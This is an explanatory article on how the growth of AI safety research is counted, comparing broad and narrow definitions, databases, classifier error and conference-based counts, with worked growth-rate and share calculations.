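# The growth of AI safety research output: counts, growth models and what drives them

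## AI safety research and the arithmetic of growth

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) set much of the field's early technical agenda, and the number of papers has risen steeply since. Measuring this growth with bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, requires a rule for deciding which papers belong to the field and a corpus (a defined collection of papers) to apply it to. Researchers disagree about both, so a growth figure means little without the definition, corpus and years behind it.

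### The broad and the narrow definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. They argue for a very broad definition, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the same community often talks as though its subject were catastrophes caused by future systems, with bias, privacy and misinformation at the edge of the field or outside it. People who count AI safety papers have used both the broad and the narrow meaning.

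The broad definition of AI safety research covers work on almost any concern about AI harm or failure. The main version used for counts comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO counts a paper if its main subject is making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, under real-world conditions. The topics include robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability, undesired bias, and alignment (making a system act on human values and intentions). ETO chose a broad definition to capture many plausible views of the field, and it asks readers to treat its counts as estimates.

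The narrow definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used this definition to classify 69,290 conference papers, although their paper is a critique of how much it excludes. They chose it because it matches leading AI companies' frameworks for the risks that would make them act, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They put research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination, in a separate ethics class. They put work on robustness and explanation for narrow or deployed models in a reliability class, so that general gains in reliability would not count as safety work.

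The same paper can be classified differently under different definitions of AI safety research. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) compared the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers across groups of people. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a benchmark that tests how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. Both are safety papers under ETO's rules, which explicitly include bias and robustness. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, *Gender Shades* is ethics and the image benchmark is reliability.

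*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a person could supervise a more capable AI system by judging a debate between it and another AI system. In a 2022 paper, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to follow instructions using human feedback. Both papers concern getting capable systems to do what people want, and both fit either definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, takes the broad view by including both the instruction-following paper and the image benchmark in its table of influential safety work.

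Some papers in the narrow set fall outside the broad one. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, a rule that, read literally, removes even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It also excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning and is less likely to count papers on public policy. Silva and Oduro count policy and governance as part of safety, along with attacks that extract training data from large language models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, covers only technical work, mainly on general-purpose AI. It excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars, whereas ETO uses a self-driving car to explain the term "intended function" in its definition.

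Part of the disagreement reflects a social divide between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety and ethics and found that 83% of collaborations were within one community or the other. A count under the broad definition therefore combines communities that seldom write together and may grow at different rates.

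### Where the work appears

Papers are easiest to count when a field has its own journals, and AI safety has mostly lacked them. When ETO wrote its definition, the field had no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading paper repositories. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that it had no independent conference either, only workshops and panels at larger conferences. That has changed somewhat. Roytburg and Miller could draw on three conferences devoted to safety or ethics, and their own paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of another, held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

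Most of the work is still scattered. Some of it is in general journals, but much of the technical part goes to the large machine learning conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In computer science, these conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. Reviewers assess the submissions, and the organisers accept a fraction of them. Each conference also has workshops, which are smaller meetings on one theme, but people who count accepted papers often include only the main track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had six papers at a workshop on AI governance at ICML 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and a main-track count would miss all of them.

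Researchers also post preprints, papers made public before or without peer review, typically on the server arXiv. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that arXiv is often the first outlet for safety research, and they list its near-absence from their review as a limitation. Roytburg and Miller deliberately excluded it. Researchers often post a paper on arXiv while a conference is reviewing it, so anyone who counts both preprints and conference papers risks counting the same paper twice.

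A search limited to one type of outlet can miss most of the research on a topic. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies relevant to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Of these, 40 were journal articles, 35 were arXiv preprints and 31 were conference papers. A search of journals alone, the largest group, would have found 36% of the studies.

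Companies release part of their safety research as blog posts, test results and policy documents. The OpenAI entry in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists ordinary papers alongside a revised risk framework and the findings of a joint testing exercise with Anthropic. Much argument also takes place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe these websites as central for certain communities but did not cover them. The choice of corpus can exclude work that fits the chosen definition. *AI Safety via Debate* qualifies under either definition, but it came out on arXiv, so a count of conference papers would not include it.

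### Counts and growth rates

Suppose a corpus holds 100 AI safety papers from year 1, 150 from year 2, 225 from year 3 and 338 from year 4. These counts are invented, as are the two totals for all AI papers in the same corpus.

| Year | Annual count | Growth on the year before | Cumulative count | All AI papers, growing 50% a year | Safety share | All AI papers, growing 20% a year | Safety share |
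|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 250 | 7,500 | 2.0% | 6,000 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 225 | 50% | 475 | 11,250 | 2.0% | 7,200 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 338 | 50% | 813 | 16,900 | 2.0% | 8,640 | 3.9% |

The annual count is the number of papers published in one year, and the cumulative count is the total up to and including that year. Because a cumulative count cannot fall, it is a poor way to detect a slowdown. If output halved in year 5, to 169 papers, the annual count would drop by 50% while the cumulative count rose by 21%, to 982. The two counts also grow at different rates when annual growth is steady. In years 2 to 4, the annual count rises by 50% each year, while the cumulative count rises by 150%, then 90%, then 71%.

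The annual growth rate $g$ is the percentage by which a count rises from one year to the next. Over several years growth compounds, so the average rate comes from a root and not from a division:

$$g = \left(\frac{338}{100}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 0.50$$

Dividing the total rise of 238% by three years gives 79%, which is too high for the annual growth rate. A field that grew by 79% a year from 100 papers would publish more than 570 in year 4, while a 238% rise gives 338.

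The doubling time is how long a count takes to double at a constant growth rate. It is the $T$ that solves $(1+g)^T = 2$, so

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 50% growth a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.405, or 1.71 years, a little over 20 months. This matches the series, where the annual count passes 200 between year 2 and year 3. At 10% a year, the doubling time would be 7.3 years. A doubling time restates a growth rate in a form that is easier to picture, but it isn't evidence that the rate will last.

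Growth percentages above 100 are often misread. A count that grows by 300% ends at four times its starting value, because the increase is added to the original, so 100 papers become 400. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that AI safety research under the broad definition grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, which means 4.15 times as many articles, not 3.15.

Confusing percentage growth with a growth multiple also distorts comparisons between countries. In ETO's later tables, English-language article output grew 66% for the United States and 365% for China from 2019 to 2024. China's percentage is five and a half times the American one. The corresponding multiples are 1.66 and 4.65 (arithmetic from ETO's figures), so China's multiple is 2.8 times the American one.

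### Shares

A share is the number of AI safety papers as a percentage of all papers in the same corpus and year. In the first of the two invented cases, the annual count more than triples in three years but the share stays at 2%, because everything else grew just as fast. In the second case, the safety paper counts are the same but the share almost doubles. The growth multiple of the share equals the growth multiple of the count divided by that of the whole corpus.

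ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported that AI safety research, broadly defined, grew 312% between 2018 and 2023. AI research as a whole also grew, and safety was still only about 2% of it, the same rough estimate as in the edition a year earlier. Silva and Oduro, who used the narrow definition and looked at ten conferences, found a large increase in safety's share. Their count of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. The conferences themselves grew 2.9-fold over those years (calculated from their totals), so safety's share grew 13-fold. They report shares to separate the growth of safety research from the growth of the conferences.

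AI safety's share of AI publications is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how both fields are defined. AI is no easier to delimit than AI safety. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) cites earlier work in which different search strategies produced corpora of substantially different size, with no agreed bibliometric definition of AI to choose between them. A broader definition of AI lowers the safety share even when the number of safety papers stays the same.

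### Why growth charts use a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart, the invented series rises by 50, then 75, then 113 papers. The line curves upward, so growth seems to accelerate even though the rate is 50% throughout. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the three steps have the same height and the line is straight. Exponential growth, meaning growth at a constant percentage rate, always forms a straight line on this scale. A steeper line means a higher rate, and a bend marks a break, which is a date when the growth rate changes.

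A logarithmic scale also keeps the early years readable. On an ordinary chart tall enough for 1,282 papers, a year with 34 is barely above zero. But a logarithmic axis cannot show zero, and it gives a rise from 5 papers to 10 the same height as a rise from 500 to 1,000. Five extra papers may be due to chance or to a few mistakes by a classifier, the model that labels papers as safety research based on their text, so steep slopes at the left edge of the chart may not reflect real growth.

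### What people want from the numbers

Funders want to know where research is thin. Casper and Mindermann hope their agenda will inform research funding, and say that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. The safety share of AI papers is a rough check on that claim, since it measures papers rather than money. Others use publication data for forecasting. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), for example, predicts which AI topics will emerge between 2026 and 2028.

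Paper counts are a crude measure for all of these uses because they give a careless paper the same weight as a decisive one. Citations help a little, but they track attention more than quality. According to ETO, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A large total also does not mean that the important problems get much work. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed, 28 dealt with control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk.

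Counts of AI safety research omit work that companies keep private and work that is too undeveloped to publish. Reviewers who look for undeveloped work may not find much. Arb Research, which compiled the 2025 *Shallow review*, tried to include early-stage ideas but conceded that it had mostly captured "things you can write a paper on already".

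## Counts of AI safety papers in the whole scholarly literature

To count AI safety papers across the whole literature, researchers start with a database that covers every field. They define AI safety research, use keywords or a classifier to find papers that fit, remove duplicates, and assign each paper a year and one or more countries. Every step affects the total, and some also affect the growth rate. The largest such counts come from ETO, which uses the broad definition and describes its method in enough detail to follow.

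### ETO's corpus

ETO draws on its Merged Academic Corpus, which holds records of more than 280 million articles from five sources: The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The same paper often appears in more than one source. According to ETO's *Documentation: Merged Academic Corpus*, ETO treats two records as one article if they match on at least two of four items: the title, the abstract, the reference list and the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). A match on one item is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. ETO also merges records from the same year whose titles and abstracts are nearly identical. Duplicates are more likely to remain when records lack some of this information, and each one inflates the count.

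When sources give different years for a paper, ETO uses the earliest. It counts a paper that appeared on arXiv in late 2022 and at a conference in 2023 as a 2022 paper, whereas a count of conference papers would put it in 2023. If a field grows by a third every year, dating all its papers one year earlier raises each annual count by a third but leaves the growth rate unchanged.

An article counts once for each country where its authors' listed organisations are based. An article with one author in London and another in Beijing counts once for the United Kingdom and once for China, so the country totals add up to more than the world total. About 21% of articles in the corpus have no author data, so they count for no country.

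### How the classifier works

ETO finds AI safety papers in two stages. It first identifies articles about AI using models trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers. These models cover articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract. A separate classifier then picks out the safety papers among the AI articles, so it can't find any that the first stage missed.

There is no arXiv tag for AI safety, so ETO's staff made their own examples by reading the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marking each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers at Georgetown independently marked 256 of these articles using the same written definition, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Some of the articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops, where borderline cases are probably common, so disagreement across all AI papers may be lower.

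A few thousand examples are not many for training a classifier, so ETO supplemented them using weak supervision, a technique that combines the results of many rough, hand-written rules into provisional labels. Most of its 83 rules looked for keywords, text patterns or date ranges in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and 14 relied on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, according to its *How we define AI safety*. The rules labelled a training set that included unmarked AI articles, and ETO trained the final classifier on those labels.

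On hand-labeled articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% (the percentage of flagged papers that are about safety) and a recall of 79.8% (the percentage of safety papers that it flags). False positives and missed papers partly cancel out in a total count. At these rates, 100 flagged papers would include 73 safety papers, and the classifier would have missed another 18 or 19, so the true number would be about 92.

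But safety papers were much more common in the test than they are in AI research. ETO's published precision, recall and macro-averaged F1 (a score that combines both classes) imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. At that error rate, it would label more than 12% of all AI articles as safety research. It actually labels about 2%, so ordinary AI papers must be far easier to reject than the ones in the test. Precision in the full corpus could therefore be higher or lower than the 73.1% measured in the test.

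ETO's use of publication year is a problem for measuring growth. Most safety papers are recent, so a recent date is useful evidence for classifying individual papers. But if the final classifier learned this pattern, it would flag a 2022 paper more readily than an identical paper from 2017, and some of the measured growth would come from the classifier itself. ETO reports one precision and one recall for all years together, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

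### ETO's results

ETO's first count came out in April 2024, when Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* covered it. It found about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with annual output up 315% over the period. The next edition moved the window forward by a year and found about 45,000 articles, up 312%. The average annual growth rates are almost the same:

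$$4.15^{1/5} - 1 \approx 32.9\% \qquad 4.12^{1/5} - 1 \approx 32.7\%$$

Both figures are calculated from ETO's percentages and correspond to a doubling time of about 2.4 years. The exponent is 1/5 because a six-year window contains five yearly steps.

The totals of 30,000 and 45,000 cover overlapping six-year windows, so the 50% rise between them does not measure growth in a single year. Steady growth of 33% a year would have raised the total to about 40,000. ETO describes an especially big jump in 2023, which would explain some of the extra 5,000. ETO also keeps adding older papers as its sources catch up, which may explain the rest.

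ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research in both editions, which seems to conflict with its own growth figures. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI articles as a whole grew 121% from 2017 to 2022, compared with the 315% for safety. These figures imply that safety's yearly share of AI research was about 1.9 times as large in 2022 as in 2017 (4.15 ÷ 2.21, calculated from ETO's growth figures).

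The 2% figure stayed flat because it is a rounded average over six years and the two windows overlap by five years. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, so 30,000 safety articles are about 2.5% of the total, though both counts are rounded. If both series had grown at constant rates, the yearly share would have risen from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. These yearly shares are estimates and the true path was probably less smooth, but the two growth figures imply that the share nearly doubled.

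ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* extended the data to 2019–2024 and gave totals for several topics, but not for AI safety. AI research as a whole kept growing. ETO's table of all AI research for those years lists 459,932 articles from China, 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. More than 130,000 of the worldwide articles, or about 7%, were about large language models, a much larger share than safety had in either earlier edition.

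### Growth by country

ETO also publishes growth figures for individual countries. The table uses a December 2024 version of its data, which covers 2017–2022. The annual rates are calculated from ETO's percentages.

| Authors' country | AI safety articles, 2017–2022 | Share of world total | Growth, 2017–2022 | Average annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 31,270 | 100% | 313% | 32.8% |
| United States | 11,170 | 36% | 181% | 23.0% |
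| United Kingdom | 2,375 | 8% | 227% | 26.7% |

American output grew more slowly than the world total, so the number of articles without an American author must have grown by more than 313%. In 2022, the American share of the year's safety articles was about two-thirds of its 2017 level (2.81 / 4.13 = 0.68). Missing affiliations could explain some of this decline, because an American paper with no recorded affiliation counts only towards the world total. If affiliations are missing more often in recent records, the true decline is smaller than the measured one.

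The percentage of safety articles with American authors also fell, from 40% in ETO's first edition to 30% in the second. But it was 36% in the December 2024 version, which covers the same years as the first edition, so about four points of the ten-point drop appear to come from revisions to the data.

Comparisons with the 2019–2024 data need more care because ETO changed its corpus in 2025. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for identifying authors' organisations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped the Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the corpus's publications. It found that the loss was fairly uniform across regions and fields and reports little effect on overall figures. But a difference between a country's older and newer totals may still come from the new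 method. A reliable comparison would require applying that method to the old years.

### Keyword and citation counts

Before ETO, most people who counted safety papers used keyword searches. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, ran 13 queries in Scopus, the Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. One query combined "AI" with "reward hacking", "wireheading" and similar terms. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. They found a large increase in papers from 2015, and work on interpretability and explainable AI contributed the most to it.

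A 90% relevance target limits false positives but doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search misses. It also depends on what the searchers accept as relevant. "Fuzzy systems" was a keyword on 929 of the papers found and "genetic algorithms" on 738, so the set contains a lot of older work on making models understandable, little of which would fit the narrow definition. A search like this can find safety papers from decades before AI safety was a named field, which raises the early counts and so lowers the measured growth rate.

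Looser searches return more papers but need more checking. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the Web of Science and Scopus for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with words for the stages of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening, they kept 383, or 14%. Some of the rejected papers did concern safety but applied only to one specialised use, so the 86% rejection rate overstates the search's error rate. The yearly totals in their final set rise from 2016, similar to the rise from 2015 in Juric and colleagues' data. However, the whole set is less than a hundredth the size of ETO's total for 2018–2023.

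The word "alignment" is especially unreliable because it also describes matching images to text and matching words across languages. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) began with 37,260 papers published since 2022 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research. Annotators read the titles and abstracts of 790 papers preselected from these and judged 497 (63%) to be about alignment in the relevant sense.

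The most recent keyword study covers Scopus papers from 1995 to June 2025. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, found that 81.58% of these papers came from the last five years. This percentage contains information about growth. If output grows at a constant annual rate $g$ over a long period, the fraction of all papers that date from the last five years is

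$$1 - (1+g)^{-5}$$

Setting this equal to 0.8158 gives growth of about 40% a year, or about 36% if the "five years" ran from January 2020 to June 2025. Azmi and colleagues report that growth sped up in 2020, so a constant rate is only an approximation, but the result is close to ETO's 33% despite the different search. Their set is far smaller than ETO's. Its papers had 3,971 citations in total, while 45,000 articles with ETO's average of 28 citations would have about 1.26 million.

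Researchers can use citation links to find papers that keyword searches miss. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) began with groups of papers that cite one another. They used keywords to find 42 groups that might contain safety research, then narrowed these to 13 by reading paper titles. They estimated the percentage of relevant papers in each and discarded any group below 40%. The remaining eight groups, which covered robustness, interpretability and reward learning (training a system to infer what its objective should be), contained 15,197 papers. Nearly 30% of these were in one group about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

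This method finds papers that belong to the same literature but use different terms. But it also includes irrelevant papers in safety-heavy groups and misses safety papers scattered through other groups. The method is also hard to repeat. An update to the citation map replaced the original groups before the study was published, so Toner and Acharya listed the closest matches in the new map.

### Hand-picked collections and forum posts

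The narrowest counts come from people selecting papers by hand. Riedel and Deibel (2020) built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. They aimed to cover all conventional research from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant safety focus, and found about 360 items. The database also held about 570 other items, including earlier work and less traditional formats, but they did not claim to cover these completely.

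*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* used a stricter test for borderline papers than whether their topic matched. In a comment on it, one of the compilers doubted whether papers by Hendrycks belonged, because that work would probably exist even if nobody were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. Under this rule, two papers with the same method and result could be labelled differently because they were written for different reasons. The rule would be hard to apply with a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts, but it excludes work that would have happened anyway, which makes up a large part of a broad count.

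The two parts of the database cannot be joined into a growth curve, because coverage is partial before 2016 and nearly complete afterwards, which would look like growth even if output had been constant. For later years, the organisation-based rule also misses safety work by people at universities and companies without a safety focus. If such people entered the field faster than the specialist organisations grew, the count would understate growth.

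*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) included online forum posts as well as preprints. It used unsupervised analysis, which groups texts by content without predefined labels. Forum posts matter for a count of the narrow field because, as Juric and colleagues observed, a considerable amount of interesting safety work appears only in blogs and their comments.

Forum posts are difficult to add to a count of papers. A post can be a full research report or a few paragraphs of speculation, and many have no abstract, reference list or institutional affiliation. The same result may appear as a post, then a preprint, then a conference paper, with a different title each time. A combined total therefore depends on the minimum standard set for posts and on how well the counter matches different versions of the same work. Keeping posts in a separate series is safer for measuring growth,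 so that a shift from forums to arXiv does not look like an increase in research.

### How classifier errors distort growth

Even a very accurate classifier can give a badly wrong growth rate when the field is small. Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 90% of true safety papers and 0.5% of other AI papers, and safety's true share of AI papers rises 20-fold, from 0.3% to 6%. For every 100,000 AI papers, the classifier would produce the following counts.

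| | True safety papers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 300 | 270 | 499 | 0.77% | 35% |
| Late year | 6,000 | 5,400 | 470 | 5.87% | 92% |

The measured share grows less than 8-fold. In the early year, most of the flagged papers are false positives, because the 0.5% of other papers that are wrongly flagged outnumber the 90% of safety papers that are correctly flagged. By the late year, false positives have little effect. Missed papers alone don't distort the growth figure. With no false positives and a constant recall of 90%, the measured growth would be exactly 20-fold.

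If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the measured share. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and measured share $m$, the true share is

$$p = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

For the early year, this gives (0.77% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.3%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate, $f$. An estimate of 0.3% for $f$ would imply that the share had grown 12-fold, while an estimate of 0.7% would imply 75-fold growth. If a researcher estimates $f$ by running the classifier on 2,000 papers that are not about safety, the expected number of false positives is 10, but chance alone could easily make it 6 or 14, which would produce those two wrong estimates. For a small field, it is better to read all the flagged papers from the early years, when there are few of them.

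ETO's growth figure could be too low for the same reason. If its test precision of 73.1% also held for the 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and false positives grew in line with AI research as a whole, then correctly flagged safety papers would have increased by about 440% rather than 315%, assuming steady growth in both series. This is only an illustration, since the precision in the full corpus is unknown. The classifier's use of publication year could instead make the growth figure too high.

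### Coverage, delays and changing vocabulary

No database covers all of the research, and changes to a database can change its count. Web of Science and Scopus mainly cover formally published work, while Google Scholar finds more preprints but varies greatly in quality. ETO's corpus includes arXiv but misses many papers in Chinese journals, and its AI safety classifier handles only papers with English titles or abstracts, so its Chinese totals are too low by an unknown amount. If Chinese researchers published a growing percentage of their safety work in English, ETO would overstate growth.

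Databases also correct their older records. OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources, merged 27,728 duplicate journal records in about two weeks, which would mainly affect counts that select papers by journal. A growth rate is most reliable when all its years come from one version of the database. For AI safety, researchers can do this with the labels that ETO publishes for OpenAlex and updates monthly, though these cover only one of the five sources in ETO's full corpus.

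Indexing delays make counts for the most recent years too low. ETO warns that its latest two years may be materially incomplete. If true output grows by 33% but the database has only 80% of the latest year's papers, measured growth is 6% (1.33 × 0.8 = 1.06). If the last year of ETO's first window were also missing 20% of its papers, a true rise of 315% would be measured as 232%. A drop in the latest years is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown until those years are fully indexed.

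The smaller studies have this problem too. Juric and colleagues collected their data on 26 January 2020, less than four weeks after the end of their last year. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished searching on 1 November 2023, and the Scopus study ended in June 2025, so their final years would be incomplete even if there were no delay. One remedy is to drop the newest years. Another is to compare each year's count at a fixed time after the year ended, such as 18 months, but this requires saved copies of the database.

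Changes in vocabulary are harder to correct because they alter a classifier's recall over time. If there are no false positives but recall rises from 60% to 90% as researchers adopt terms the classifier recognises, a true 20-fold increase appears as a 30-fold increase. If researchers adopt new terms that the classifier was not trained on, recall falls and the count understates growth. ETO's classifier appears to date from the launch of ETO's Research Almanac in May 2023, so it may miss some later work on language models unless the abstract also uses older safety terms.

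Established topics change names too. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces research on reward modelling, in which a system learns a measure of good behaviour from human judgements. Reward modelling's last separate milestone was in 2017, but the work continued until 2025 as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By then it had become part of mainstream machine learning. Juric and colleagues' 2020 queries contain "reward hacking" and "value alignment" but not RLHF. Adding RLHF would find safety research that the old terms miss, but also many papers that use the method only to build better chatbots.

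Institutions have also been changing their names, as when the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. If authors change their wording in the same way, a search for "AI safety" will find a smaller share of the field each year. Authors can also apply a fashionable safety label to work they were already doing, which raises the count without adding research. Researchers can test for both effects by hand-labelling a random sample of AI papers from each year, chosen without keywords. If 2% of AI papers are about safety, though, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 of them, so a precise estimate for every year would require reading many thousands of papers.

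## Counts of AI safety papers at the large machine learning conferences

Counting only conference papers covers less research than counting a whole literature, but it is easier. Organisers publish complete lists of accepted papers, so nobody has to merge duplicate records or wait years for a database to catch up. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences to compare branches of AI. They chose conferences because earlier research suggested that the best ones are as influential as high-quality journals, and because open databases now hold reliable records of their papers.

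Two datasets from 2026 apply the narrow definition of AI safety research to these lists. The AI Safety Research Tracker covers three conferences, and Silva and Oduro's dataset covers ten. In both, the annual count has roughly doubled every year on average, while ETO's broad count of the whole literature grew by about 33% a year.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The tracker covers 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability (which includes truthfulness and explainable AI), or general capabilities. The safety class, which is for work on frontier systems and misalignment, contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. The compilers published their prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone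 can check a label.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth in safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 189% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 110% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 266% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 101% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

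The last column is calculated from the counts. Between 2019 and 2025, the last complete year, the number of safety papers rose 83-fold. The average annual growth rate is

$$\left(\frac{744}{9}\right)^{1/6} - 1 \approx 109\%$$

which corresponds to a doubling time of just over 11 months. This rate is less precise than it looks because it starts from nine papers. If the 2019 count had been 6, the same calculation would give 123%, and if it had been 12, it would give 99%. Starting from 2020 gives 96%, and starting from 2021 gives 121%. The data support "roughly doubling every year" but not a more exact figure.

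False positives can hide growth in a small field, but the tracker's low early counts limit their effect here. Even if all nine 2019 papers counted as safety research were mistakes, the model would have wrongly flagged only 0.33% of that year's papers. At that rate, about 40 of the 744 papers counted for 2025 would be mistakes. False negatives are a bigger concern, because a 2026 language model may miss early safety research that uses older vocabulary.

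The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS takes place late in the year. The count rose 34%, from 744 to 999, but the 2025 figure covers three conferences and the 2026 figure covers two. ICLR and ICML accepted 7,033 papers in 2025, according to Silva and Oduro's totals. If 6.1% of these were about safety, the two conferences had about 430 safety papers that year, and the 2026 count is 2.3 times as large. The 6.1% share is a reasonable assumption because the tracker's compilers found similar safety shares at all three conferences. On this estimate, growth in 2026 was at least as fast as in 2025.

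### Larger conferences and a larger share

The 83-fold rise in the tracker's safety papers splits into growth of the conferences and growth of safety's share:

$$\frac{744}{9} = \frac{12{,}249}{2{,}701} \times \frac{6.07\%}{0.333\%} \approx 4.5 \times 18$$

From 2019 to 2025, the number of papers accepted by the three conferences grew about 4.5-fold (29% a year), and the share on safety grew about 18-fold (62% a year). If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

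Safety's share rose 2.7-fold in 2024 but only 1.5-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026. ICLR and ICML accepted about 70% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, so the growth of the conferences contributed more to that year's increase in safety papers than the rising share did.

### Silva and Oduro's ten conferences

Silva and Oduro's corpus adds a fourth general AI conference (AAAI), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). They classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 in two stages. A language model first screened every title and abstract, leaving borderline papers in for the second stage to check, which produced 3,172 candidates. A model with a longer prompt then classified safety as a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal of each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where safety was a side note, which left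 2,182.

The confirmed count rose from 34 papers (0.5% of the corpus) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The average growth rate, calculated from the first and last counts, is 107% a year.

The second stage has a large effect on that rate. Silva and Oduro report that the screened share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year, and they take this as evidence that the trend is not an artefact of the screening. Both shares rise by about the same number of points, but their growth rates differ. The confirmed share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, a 13-fold increase. Adding 1.5 points to both figures gives a rise from 2.0% to 7.9%, a 4-fold increase, and the screened count would then have grown by roughly 60% a year.

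The confirmed series fits the narrow definition better because it excludes papers that mention safety only in passing. Silva and Oduro checked the second stage by repeating the classification on a sample using Gemma 4, a model from a different family. Where the two models disagreed about whether safety or ethics was a real goal of a paper, a human reviewer agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases, which is some evidence that the second stage worked. Still, this was their least reliable label. The models gave the same answer for 85% of papers, but most papers were judged to have such a goal, so much of that agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

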